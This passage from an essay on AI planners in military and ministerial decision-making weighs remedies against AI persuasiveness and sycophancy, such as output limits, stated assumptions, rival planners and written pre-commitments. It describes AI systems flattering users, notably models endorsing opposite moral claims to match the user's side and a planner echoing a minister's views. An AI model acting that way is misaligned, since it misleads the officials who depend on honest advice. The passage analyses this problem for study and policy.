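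Wilcox and Metcalf would also keep officers between the AI planner and the politician. An officer would brief the plan and answer for its consequences. A staff that no longer understood its own plan would work without the AI until it did. Wilcox and Pfaff recall Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and conclude that planning loses much of its benefit when people are taken out of it.

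This position has a lot to recommend it. The minister gets an adviser whom he can dismiss and a court can try. An officer explaining a plan aloud also cannot make 37 checkable claims as quickly as a chatbot can, so he works under something like the limit that removed the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

But the line between prediction and judgment is no clearer than Huntington's line between politics and military affairs. Someone has to decide whether the planner forecasts casualties, missile stocks or the patience of allies, and that choice affects which plan looks best. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this, and want people to choose what to predict as well as make the judgments.

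Their case also relied partly on what AI could not do in 2020. By July 2025, Donovan would recommend a national policy to anyone who asked. Whether or not its advice was good, machines now offer judgments as readily as predictions. The better argument for leaving judgment to people is that voters cannot dismiss a machine, and it does not weaken as models improve.

Officers can also defer to the planner, and this is the harder problem. If a general accepts its recommendation and presents it as his own, the minister hears it backed by military authority, which is close to what Echevarria feared. At a minimum, the general should say which parts of the plan the AI drafted and which of its numbers his staff checked.

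### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Limiting how much an AI says, and how fast, is the only remedy here that researchers have tested in a controlled experiment. It reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of the best debaters, which is still high. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test coaching for listeners, which would be closer to what a minister needs. Kwik thinks users must also be trained because better design alone can never completely remove sycophancy, but his argument is theoretical.

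Wilcox and Pfaff want planning systems to show their uncertainty and be open about their data. Churchill's questions about the invasion exercise show how useful stated assumptions can be. If Donovan had marked its movement times as guesses, its users would have known which numbers to check. But a planner that lists two hundred assumptions only adds more claims, and people may find the length convincing. It should state only the few that would change its recommendation if false, such as that the enemy has fuel for only ten days.

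Rival planners can catch each other's mistakes if they make different ones. If each of two planners misses a fatal flaw 20 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If they learned from the same data and always fail together, both will miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second planner will give the minister only false confidence. A government could estimate how often both planners miss the same flaw by planting flaws in practice plans, and should do so before it pays for a second system.

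The best evidence for rivalry comes from research on human advisers. Tyler Jost found that governments miscalculate least when their agencies can see and criticise one another's information. This suggests that a minister would learn more from civilian analysts if they and the officers could examine each other's inputs and argue in front of him about why their forecasts differ. If a separate office gave him its own AI forecast in private, he would have two numbers and no way to choose between them.

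Echevarria warned that under such an arrangement each side would try to buy better analysis than the other, and the company with the best record would become a "third interlocutor" in the dialogue, not necessarily to the politicians' benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues have a similar worry about persuasion, because even if both sides have access to the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will generate arguments for. Civilian analysts therefore need the skill to test a supplier's system as well as the money to subscribe to it.

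The evidence for requiring dissent is weaker. A minister can order an AI planner to argue against its own recommendation, and it will probably produce a good list of objections. But it would do the same for a sound plan, so he cannot judge from the list how doubtful the plan is. In the ELEPHANT tests, models often endorsed incompatible moral claims, depending on which side the user took. An officer who risks his career to dissent gives the minister better evidence of a problem. The AI's objections are still useful if people check them, though leaders may not act on them. The SIGMA war games of 1964 produced a serious warning about Vietnam that had little effect on policy.

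Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they consult an AI. They did not test this advice, and their game of 18 July gives little reason to think it would work, since the team there had to wait and still fixed on Donovan's first answer. A minister could go further than waiting and commit to a view, by writing down which outcomes he would accept, how many casualties he expects and which plan he favours before he reads any drafts. He might then cling to what he had written, and a sycophantic planner that read it might simply agree with him. He can reduce both risks by giving the planner his order but keeping the rest of the note private, so that the planner cannot echo opinions it has not seen and he can change his mind without embarrassment. When he compares the note with his final decision, he can at least see what changed and ask which draft changed it.
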